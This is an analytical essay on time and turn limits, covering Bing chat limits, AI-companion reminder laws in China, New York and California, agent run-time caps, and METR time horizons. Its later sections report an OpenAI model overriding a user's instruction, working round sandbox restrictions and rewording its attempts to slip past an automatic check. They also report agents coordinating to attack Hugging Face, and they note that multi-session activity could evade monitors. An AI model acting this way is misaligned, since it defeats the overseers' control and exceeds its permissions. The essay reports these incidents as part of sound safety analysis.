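Microsoft also set the limit before taking measurements that it could have made earlier. The company said that long and intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* calls that claim disingenuous, and Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* points to an online paper trail suggesting that Microsoft knew of problems in November 2022. Mehdi answered that a laboratory can reveal only so much and that some problems appear only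 with real customers. That is true of the strangest conversations, but Microsoft could have tested 15 questions in a row internally.

By April 2023, Microsoft could have measured how often harmful replies occurred at each turn of a conversation. Its document on the new Bing describes a system that simulated conversations with the chatbot and used GPT-4 to label harmful replies. The document's paragraph on conversational drift includes no such measurement, and the February 2024 version repeats that paragraph almost word for word.

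With the limit in place, Microsoft could no longer tell from its logs how many people wanted ten turns. Parakhin's remark that nobody reached 30 has a related weakness, since people who expect a limit may split up their work or go elsewhere. Some were asking for 40 or 50. Before the limit, about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, which is 25 turns if Bing's replies count as messages.

Around the end of February, Microsoft added a turn counter with traffic lights under each reply. The lights depended only on the count, so a hostile reply on the second turn would not have changed them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had objected that Microsoft was treating the failures as a matter of tone when the chatbot could defame people or suggest that users harm others; either can happen in a single reply.

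Microsoft could have kept the five-turn limit for most users and let a random sample of sessions run longer. If 3,000 sessions of up to 15 turns had produced no hostile reply, the 95% upper bound on the risk would have been about one in 1,000 per session. With roughly a million testers, Microsoft could easily have collected that sample. If any replies had been hostile, it could have learned at which turns and on which subjects the hostility began.

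## Two-hour and three-hour break reminders for AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. Unlike Bing's turn limit, which ended the conversation, the laws on AI companions require only a reminder. China requires providers to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, while New York and California require notices every three hours. Lawmakers were more concerned about users becoming attached to the model than about the model getting worse in a long chat. In explaining the rules, they gave reasons for requiring reminders, but not for choosing two or three hours.

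### What each law requires

China's measures on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated the full text as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The measures cover services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Tools for customer service, answering questions, office work, education and research are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Each time a user's continuous use passes two hours, the provider must remind the user to watch the time, in the conversation or in a pop-up window.

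New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Its reminder section, the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The section does not mention breaks.

California's law *CA SB243* requires timed reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. By default, the operator must send these users a notice at least every three hours that reminds them to take a break and states that the chatbot is not human.

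| | China | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the reminder | all users | all users | known minors |
| When | each time continuous use passes two hours | at the start, then at least every three hours | at least every three hours |
| Required message | watch the time | you are not communicating with a human | take a break; the chatbot is not human |

In a session of six and a half hours, a user in China would get reminders after two, four and six hours. A user in New York would get a notice at the start and again after three and six hours. In California, a user known to be 15 would get notices after three and six hours, and an adult would get none under the same rule. Anyone who got a notice could dismiss it and keep chatting.

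The full text of China's rules requires the two-hour reminder for every user, separately from the steps a provider must take when a user shows signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the reminder among those steps. A company that relied on the summary might remind only the users it had identified as dependent.

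### When the clock starts and stops

The Chinese measures do not define continuous use, and the American reminder provisions refer only to "continuing" interactions, so providers must decide how long a pause must be to end a session.

Suppose someone chats from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. with a 15-minute break at 8:30. If the provider ends a session after ten idle minutes, the longest session lasts 90 minutes and none of the three laws requires a timed reminder. If it ends a session after thirty idle minutes, the whole evening counts as one session, so China's two-hour reminder is due at 9 p.m. and the American three-hour reminders at 10 p.m. A provider that wants to interrupt its users as little as possible has a reason to choose the shorter idle time.

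If a session ends only after a long idle time, someone who sends a message every 20 minutes during an eight-hour working day would count as using the companion continuously all day, despite sending only about 24 messages. Counting only the minutes in which the user is typing or reading would avoid this, but the provider would have to guess when the user is reading.

A pause may restart the timer, but it does not undo the user's attachment, and a companion that stores notes still has a record of the earlier conversation. Someone who chats for an hour and fifty minutes once in the morning, once in the afternoon and once in the evening spends five and a half hours with the companion. If each pause ends the session, that person gets no reminder in China and only the first notice of the day in New York.

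It can also be unclear when a general-purpose chatbot becomes a companion. A student might use one for homework and then talk to it about a break-up. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a Chinese legal scholar who helps draft technical standards. Under his proposal, an emotional interaction would have to meet at least two of three criteria:

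- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises affects its replies.
- It replies in a "structured empathetic style".

Hong wrote this for the draft rules. A Chinese standards committee had already called for submissions on an accompanying standard. If regulators adopted his test, the clock might start only when the student mentioned the break-up.

### What China changed after the draft

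China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had already included the two-hour threshold in the draft it published for comment in December 2025, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours. The final text requires only a reminder to watch the time, but specifies that it must appear again every two hours.

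The final measures also changed how providers must respond to distress. The draft required a human operator to take over the conversation if a user clearly spoke of suicide or self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned, as Singer and Sheehan report, that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text drops the takeover and instead requires providers to offer help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when a user is clearly in danger.

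The draft allowed emotional companionship for minors if a guardian agreed. The final text bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, and requires a guardian's consent before children under 14 can use other human-like services. Providers must also offer a mode for minors with optional time limits, but the measures do not set the number of hours.

Character.AI, an American companion app, temporarily limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended such chats for them within weeks, in November 2025. The daily limit was stricter than China's reminder because it stopped the chat and counted all of the day's use, so a pause did not reset the count.

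### No recorded reason for two hours or three

Chinese officials have explained the aims of the measures but not why the reminder comes after two hours. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises the commentary that accompanied the draft, by Li Qiangzhi of a government-affiliated research academy. He named three aims: upholding human dignity, preventing addiction and dependence, and protecting life. These are reasons to interrupt long sessions, but they would support a reminder after one hour just as well as one after two. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an account on a Chinese government website of the measures' entry into force, does not mention the two hours.

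China's rules on video games are an obvious precedent. Singer and Sheehan describe the companion draft as the first use on AI of the country's anti-addiction toolkit, which includes substantial limits on how long minors may play. They do not trace the two hours to any particular game rule. Unlike the game limits, the companion reminder applies to adults too and does not restrict use.

California's bill kept its three-hour interval while the content of the reminder and the users it covered changed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the March version, which would have required operators to remind every user at least every three hours that the chatbot was not human. The bill's author argued that companion chatbots are "uniquely addictive", especially for children. That argument supports having some reminder, but neither it nor the committee's description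 of the notice explains why the interval should be three hours.

In July, when the bill still covered all users, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reported that Character.AI's average users spent around two hours a day on the app. Someone who did all of that chatting in one sitting would finish an hour before the first three-hour reminder. This suggests that the reminder would reach only people who use the app much more than average. Legislators may have wanted this, but the committee does not make that argument when it cites the figure.

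A California Legislature analysis says a later version of the bill limited the reminder to known minors and added advice to take a break. Most adults therefore no longer get the timed reminder. Operators must still disclose to them that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argues that the notice should be repeated because people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it as human, and an interruption can stop some of them from developing feelings for it. The governor's office also described the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. If Bores is right, the interruption matters more than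 the information, which users already have. But his argument gives no reason to choose three hours over one, and a three-hour timer would never interrupt users who become attached over many short chats.

Another New York State Senate text, bill A6767, has the same interval but a much blunter notice. It would have required operators to state, aloud or in bold capitals of at least 16-point type, that the companion is a computer program and "unable to feel human emotion". The provision gives no reason for choosing three hours. One state may have copied the interval from the other, or both may have taken it from an earlier text. Singer and Sheehan note that Chinese policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt it. If those experts borrowed the idea of a timed reminder, they changed the interval.

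### Hours of use and harm

The best-known experiment on chatbot use and loneliness is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They did not randomise hours, so participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a small daily minimum. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier, socialise less and depend on it more.

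The random assignment makes it possible to draw conclusions about the effects of voices and types of conversation, but the link with hours of use is only a correlation. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The Assembly committee cites MIT Media Lab research that gives some support to the second explanation. In that research, about 12% of users had turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness and 14% because of personal or mental health issues.

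A correlation like this could look like a safety boundary. Suppose 100 lonely people chat for three hours a day, 900 people who aren't lonely chat for half an hour, and chatting has no effect on anyone. In the data, everyone who chats for more than two hours would be lonely, and no one else would be. A regulator who set a two-hour limit because of this pattern would not reduce anyone's loneliness.

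To find out whether harm increases at a particular length, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, such as caps of one, two or three hours a day, and compare their loneliness and dependence months later. Neither the experiment by Fang and colleagues nor the surveys cited in support of these rules show harm changing sharply near two or three hours.

A Chinese survey shows why officials are concerned but provides little information about hours of use. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reports that researchers surveyed more than 8,500 minors in 2025 and that over 60% had used AI. More than a fifth wanted to chat only with AI rather than with real people. That preference could develop from ten minutes of chat a day. The psychologist Wang Zhechen told Xinhua that children and older people are especially prone to attachment because AI is always available,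 endlessly patient and compliant. These qualities do not depend on how long a session lasts.

The cases that prompted California's bill also developed over months. The Senate committee describes a 17-year-old who withdrew from his family and began to harm himself within six months of using companion chatbots. It also describes a 14-year-old in Florida who became increasingly isolated over months and, before he died, told a chatbot that he was thinking about suicide. Lawsuits blame the chatbots, but these accounts don't establish how common such cases are or what would have happened without the chatbots. A session timer does not detect isolation that builds over months, and it responds to a message about suicide the same way it responds to small talk.

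### Whether reminders change behaviour

In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan wrote that nobody had tested either the Chinese or the Californian approach at scale. Evidence from video games gives some reason to doubt that even limits much stricter than a reminder reduce heavy use. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) examined records of play from before and after China restricted minors' playing time in 2019 and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common.

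The study's data did not identify players' ages, so a fall in heavy gaming among minors could have been too small to show up in a total made up mostly of adults. Minors may also have played on adults' accounts. The study is therefore better evidence that the rule failed to reduce heavy gaming overall than that it failed to affect children. It doesn't show whether companion reminders work, because reminders rely on persuasion. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, and it gives nobody a reason to borrow a parent's account.

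Reminders could also do harm. A person who turned to a companion because they have nobody else may find it painful to read every three hours that nobody is there. A user who sees the same pop-up every evening may learn to close it without reading it, and then do the same with a more urgent warning that looks similar. These effects are plausible but unmeasured, and they would probably vary with the message, since "You have been chatting for two hours" should be less hurtful than "it is unable to feel human emotion".

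A provider could legally test how the time between reminders affects users. New York requires a notice at least every three hours, so a provider there could randomly assign users to notices every one, two or three hours. In China, it could compare reminders every hour with reminders every two hours. The test should measure total use over a week as well as the length of each session, because people who leave after a reminder may come back an hour later. It should also ask users about loneliness and dependence, since reminders could reduce use and still make people feel worse.

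Simply comparing use before and after 15 July 2026 would be much less informative. Xinhua reports that major Chinese platforms, including Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced shortly before the measures took effect that they were suspending their AI agent features. If people then spent less time with companions, the cause might be the suspensions rather than the reminder.

### A fixed interval or signs of distress

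A fixed interval is easy to enforce. An inspector can open the app, chat for two hours and see whether the reminder appears. The provider does not have to analyse anybody's emotions, and users can understand the rule.

Enforcement also depends on the penalty. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, so 30 days without the notice could cost an operator $450,000. Where no other Chinese law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. Chinese authorities can also order the provider to stop offering the service, which would threaten a large company far more than either fine.

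A rule based on distress or dependence targets the harm more directly than a time limit, but it is harder to apply. If 1% of 10,000 users are dependent, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 80 dependent users and 495 who are not. Only about one alert in seven would be correct, which might be good enough for a pop-up suggesting a break but would be far too low for calling a user's parents.

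Companies may also have a reason not to look for signs of dependence. China's measures require a pop-up about the chatbot's artificial nature once the provider discovers that a user is becoming dependent, and a provider that looks less carefully will find fewer cases. The measures partly address this by requiring providers to be able to warn of dependence. California's reminder has a similar weakness, because it applies only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. A reminder based only on elapsed time avoids this problem, although the provider still chooses what counts as a pause.

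The case for using both triggers is strong, provided that the response matches the evidence. Two hours of use is weak evidence that something is wrong, so it justifies a message that takes a few seconds of the user's time. A clear statement about suicide justifies immediate help at any point in the conversation. All three jurisdictions already require providers to respond to signs of suicide or self-harm, however long the user has been chatting.

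Chinese regulators may eventually be able to check the two-hour figure. Providers must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a companion service and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how the provider identifies and handles users in extreme distress. The measures do not require providers to report distress by length of use, but regulators could ask how often signs of distress appear in each half-hour of a session. As with Bing's long chats, the people who stay longest may differ from other users, so regulators would also need to compare short and long sessions by the same users.

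## How long AI agents may run unattended

A break reminder works only if somebody is reading the conversation. AI agents often run unattended, so developers rely on limits that stop the agent itself. Their published reasons for these limits mostly concern stuck runs and wasted money. The evidence is mixed on whether longer runs are also more dangerous.

### What the limits count

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, makes Inspect, a program for testing AI models. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* gives two reasons for stopping an agent. The agent may keep working on a task it has no realistic chance of finishing, or run a command that takes extremely long or never ends. UK AISI therefore advises testers to cap some combination of time, messages, turns, cost and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). In one example, an agent gets 15 minutes for a task and 3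 minutes for any single command, so that one command can't use up the full 15 minutes. UK AISI offers these values only as examples, because suitable limits depend on the task.

Other developers have had to choose default limits. Those below come from Tessl's copy of OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, from GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* and *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026), and from *Get rid of agent limit*, a forum thread where users of the coding tool Cursor quoted its error message. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or opening a file.

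| Tool | What it counts | Default limit | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | calls to the model | 10 | none for the number |
| Cursor's agent | tool calls | 10, later 25 | the feature was experimental |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | clock time for the agent's step | 20 minutes | to prevent runaway workflows |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | agents that a workflow may assign | 1 | to prevent cascades of agents |
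| GitHub's Copilot command-line tool | spending in a session | none unless the user sets one | to cap spending, especially when nobody is watching |

Cursor's reason justifies having a limit, but it would equally justify a limit of five or fifty. Users who reached the limit could type "continue" and the agent would carry on. An advantage of such limits is that they don't depend on the model's cooperation. One user repeatedly told the agent that the limit no longer applied and that it should never stop, but it still stopped at the limit.

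In OpenAI's toolkit, a turn is one call to the model, including any tool calls that result. A run that exceeds its turn limit stops with an error. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the error means the agent could not finish its task in the turns allowed, and a developer can replace it with a message asking the user to narrow the request. OpenAI therefore treats reaching the limit as a sign that the job is unfinished, and does not suggest that further calls would be dangerous.

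The effect of a limit depends on its unit as well as its number. An agent that makes three tool calls for every call to the model reaches a limit of ten tool calls on its fourth model call, but it can make 30 tool calls under a limit of ten model calls. The effect of a token limit varies even more, because an agent usually sends the whole history of its run back to the model at each call. Suppose every call adds 2,000 tokens to that history, 500 of them written by the model. A limit of 500,000 tokens runs out during the 22nd call if it counts everything, but lasts for 1,000 calls if it counts only what the model writes, which Inspect also allows.

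Even clock time can be ambiguous. Inspect has separate limits for total time and working time. Working time excludes periods when the agent is waiting, such as for a person to approve an action. Programs the agent started earlier can keep running during those periods, so a run can last much longer than its working limit. UK AISI tells testers to always set a total time limit as well.

GitHub's spending limit covers the whole session, including subagents, the helpers that the main agent starts. It is a soft limit, because a response already under way finishes before the agent stops. In an interactive session, the user can raise the limit and let the agent continue from where it stopped, but an unattended run ends.

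### How long people let agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months.

The longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks better models were not the only cause. Experienced users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work.

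A company that set its limit from normal use, so as to interrupt one turn in a thousand, would have raised it from about 25 minutes to about 45 over those months, though nothing in Anthropic's figures suggests that long turns had become safer.

Anthropic calls turn duration an "imperfect proxy for autonomy". Turns can get shorter while the agent does more on its own, because a more capable model may do the same work faster and subagents can do several parts of it at once. Anthropic also sells a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of writing, fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes, under GitHub's 20-minute default, even though the agent would take the same actions.

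Autonomy and risk also vary separately. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy and for risk, each from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks of whether a system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 3.2 | 4.4 |
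| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

An agent that checks a server all night needs little human direction and can do little damage, while one that moves reactive chemicals may cause an accident even when it does exactly what a person has just told it to do. The scores are rough, because Claude assigned them without fixed criteria and Anthropic cannot tell whether some of the actions were simulated, but they are good enough to show that a long unattended run is not necessarily risky.

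Anthropic could measure turns in Claude Code because it runs the whole product. Customers who build their own agents send requests to Anthropic's models through its public API, and the company cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session. A thousand requests from one customer may come from a single agent working for a day or from a thousand agents working for a minute each. If a law capped the length of a run, Anthropic could apply the cap to Claude Code, but it would have to rely on customers to apply it to their own agents.

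### Whether long runs go wrong more often

A run-time limit makes work safer per hour only if the hazard rate, the rate of failure among runs that have not yet failed, rises during a run. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* found, however, that a constant rate explained METR's results on 170 tasks reasonably well. METR is an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. If the rate is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks.

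Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. The shape parameter κ, which is below 1 when the rate is falling, was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and below 1 for all the others. It was about 0.37 for people doing the same tasks. Because the result held for every model, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant rate. Hamilton was more cautious, because the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for the other seven. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, and the effects of length and difficulty cannot be separated in these data.

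If the failure rate does fall within a task, short runs can make an agent less reliable. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks and has a κ of 0.6 would complete a four-hour job in one run about 20% of the time. If a limit forced it to do the job as four one-hour tasks with a fresh start each time, it would complete all four only about 6% of the time.

Splitting a job into shorter runs helps because a person can check the work between them. The time limit itself does not make the agent more likely to finish the job. If the person can recognise a failed part and allows up to three independent tries at each, the agent completes the whole job 59% of the time, compared with 49% for three tries at the undivided job.

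The hours in these analyses measure how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent runs. Ord and Hamilton compared results on short tasks with results on longer ones and did not track an agent through a run, so their curves don't show what happens after an agent has run for 20 minutes. The curves also show little about very long jobs, since METR's tests include only about 230 tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours, as METR (2026) notes.

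Less encouragingly, agents can become less accurate as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on artificial tasks with exact answers. In one task, an agent had to follow a hidden chain in which each link revealed only the next. DeepSeek-V3 completed every chain of two or four links, 67% of those with eight and 27% of those with sixteen. Across the study's longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 44% in the last third.

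Mittal interprets the fall in accuracy as a rising hazard rate, which is the chance of a first error at each step if there has been none so far. A constant hazard rate could also produce the fall, because agents that made a mistake rarely recovered. If the rate were 3% at every step and every step after an error was wrong, accuracy would be 86% at the fifth step and 47% at the twenty-fifth.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on 23,392 attempts by ten models and concludes that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. Qwen3 30B fits that conclusion. It completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant rate predicts 33%. Average success across all ten models, however, fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a predicted 34% or so. Averaging over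 models of different quality may account for part of that gap, but the general claim still looks weak.

Earlier failures in a run may matter more than how long it has lasted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results for an agent built on the older model GPT-4, whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. An agent that has just failed an edit in its third minute may therefore be less reliable than one that has worked for an hour without problems.

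The same work models a run of 100 steps in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of ending the run at each step. About 10% of runs finish if the agent never corrects an error, and about 60% finish if it has a 25% chance of correcting the error at each step. Changing the time limit could not produce this improvement in a job that needs 100 steps.

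*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes a study of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which mistakes tended to start early and become visible late. A time limit can therefore end a run before a mistake is visible. An agent stopped after 20 minutes may have made a wrong assumption in the second minute that would have caused a visible failure in the fortieth. The log then records a clean stop, and the next agent or person builds on the faulty work.

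### A model that kept trying

None of these studies measured harm. An agent that gives up after two minutes counts as a failure, though it has probably damaged nothing, and one that finishes its task by using access it was not supposed to have counts as a success. The failure rate could therefore fall during a run while the chance of a harmful action rises, because the agent keeps looking for ways to finish the task.

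OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use inside the company of a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the restrictions of their closed environment. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way to act outside that environment. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

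In one case, the model found a better way to train a small language model. Its user had told it to report the result only on an internal channel, but the public project it was working on had instructions to submit results to that project. The model followed the project's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions in order to submit the result.

A 20-minute limit might well have stopped that attempt, but it might equally have stopped the useful research. A two-hour limit would have stopped neither. This model took an hour to find this weakness, but a faster model might need ten minutes, and a model that can read notes from its last session might carry on after a restart.

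In another case, the model took a series of steps that each looked acceptable on their own. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. After an automatic check blocked one attempt, it changed its approach so that the check no longer detected it. A control that checks only whether the next action is allowed can miss such a sequence, even in a short run.

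OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. This is the most direct evidence that the risk of harm can rise with length, because a restriction given at the start of a run stops working if the model forgets it. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs. OpenAI did not publish how quickly the models forgot instructions, so outsiders cannot derive a time limit from this finding.

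Restarting an agent with its instructions repeated can bring them back to the model's attention, but it can also remove information that the agent needs to do the work. Mittal found that agents did worse when they kept only a short summary and the latest part of their history. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about half with the shortened history and by about a third with the full one.

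OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it for limited internal use, the company turned the incidents into new tests, gave users a better view of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. Because the monitor responds to what the agent has done, it can step in within minutes or let a harmless run continue for days.

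To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In July 2026, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since the model's return. But it did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions caught, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in each replay. The monitor is a more relevant safeguard than a timer, but OpenAI's account lacks the detail needed to show how much safer it made the model.

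Frequent restarts could weaken a monitor that reviews each session separately. An agent that carries notes from one session to the next could spread a harmful sequence of actions over several sessions, each of which looks harmless.

### Many agents at once

A time limit on each agent does not limit the total time a group of agents can run. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. If every agent ran for its full 20 minutes before starting the next three, 364 agents would run within two hours, for a combined 121 hours, without any of them exceeding its limit.

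By default, a GitHub workflow can assign only one agent, which would reduce the total in those two hours to six. A chain of single agents could still continue indefinitely, so developers can also set a time after which a workflow can no longer start. GitHub also prevents the account that posts an agent's results from triggering further workflows.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Even with a 20-minute limit on each agent, 1,200 agents could do a total of 400 hours of work.

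### Limits on time and limits on actions

A run-time limit can be useful even if it does not mark the point where longer runs become unsafe, because it caps exposure to faults, including ones nobody anticipated. It also ends stuck runs, which worry UK AISI and occur in ordinary use too. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions by Claude Code users, 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much.

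A timer also gives people a chance to check the agent's work, although they may not take it. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, and the share was over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A forced stop would add little for a user who is already watching. It would matter more on an unattended run, but only if somebody then read what the agent had done.

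Stopping an agent can also do damage. An agent moving a company's files to a new system may leave them split between the old system and the new one when its time runs out. A limit for that kind of work needs a safe way to stop, such as letting the agent finish its current batch, which means the agent can run past the limit.

The alternatives to a time limit are to limit an agent's permissions, the irreversible actions it may take without approval, or how much a group of agents may do in total. Suppose an agent can send 50 emails a minute and starts writing to a company's customers by mistake. The table shows how many emails it could send in 20 minutes.

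| Limit | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes for each agent | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| No permission to send email | 0 | 0 |
| A person approves each email | only those approved | only those approved |
| 100 emails a day for all agents together | 100 | 100 |

Restricting an agent's permissions provides protection from the start of a run. GitHub's agents can only read by default, and a separate system checks and records anything they try to write. But an agent that isn't allowed to send email can't send useful emails either. As OpenAI's model showed, a persistent agent may also look for a way around the restriction, so permissions need monitoring too.

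Requiring approval for irreversible actions lets the agent be allowed to do more. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks an agent to delete a company's live database. A reviewer rejects the tool call, and the agent gets a message telling it to ask for confirmation or propose something safer. A ten-turn limit would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent could have done it on the first turn.

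Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would probably not take much of people's time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls it studied were irreversible. If those calls were spread randomly, a run of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are surely concentrated in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, so many agents would never need approval.

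Irreversible actions are not always obvious in advance. Deleting a public post, for example, undoes it only if nobody has read it. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission that its model had made against instructions, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries of their own.

A cap on total effect is the best limit for large groups of agents, but someone has to choose what to count. Spending is the easiest to count, and GitHub's Copilot limit already includes subagents. But spending is another proxy for harm, because deleting a thousand customer records may cost less than summarising one long report. Counting records changed, messages sent or payments made would measure harm more closely.

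Such a cap also requires an operator to know which agents to count together. A company can count the emails that leave its own server, whichever agent wrote them, but Anthropic cannot group a customer's requests into sessions. Exemptions can also defeat a cap. GitHub lets developers limit how many workflows each person may start in an hour, but by default the limit exempts administrators and anyone else allowed to change the code.

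## Task length as a threshold for judging a model safe

Evaluators and AI companies have also used task length, measured by how long a task would take a human, to judge in advance whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. They reason that if a model usually fails at tasks that would take an expert two days, it cannot yet replace AI researchers or survive on its own on the internet. In November 2025, METR judged that the models OpenAI might develop over the next six months would stay below 20 hours on this scale, and that models below that level would not be capable enough to pose these dangers.

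### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR sets a task's length by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as fast as they can, then taking the geometric mean of their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

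METR then gives an agent six independent runs at each task, with a limit on tokens and time, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance of success is 80%.

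For OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Together these imply that b, the slope of the logistic curve relating success to task length, is about 0.82. On that curve, the model would complete 69% of one-hour tasks, 29% of eight-hour tasks and 16% of twenty-hour tasks. The curve falls smoothly through 50% at 2 hours 42 minutes, so the model's ability does not change abruptly there.

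The horizon measures difficulty, not run time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining small tasks also doesn't make a longer one. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

METR's contractors know less about a project than its regular staff would, so a two-hour task in the suite is closer to two hours of work for a new hire. A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a dangerous task of that length is among those it always completes, the 50% figure makes the model look safer than it is.

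### The projection to 20 hours

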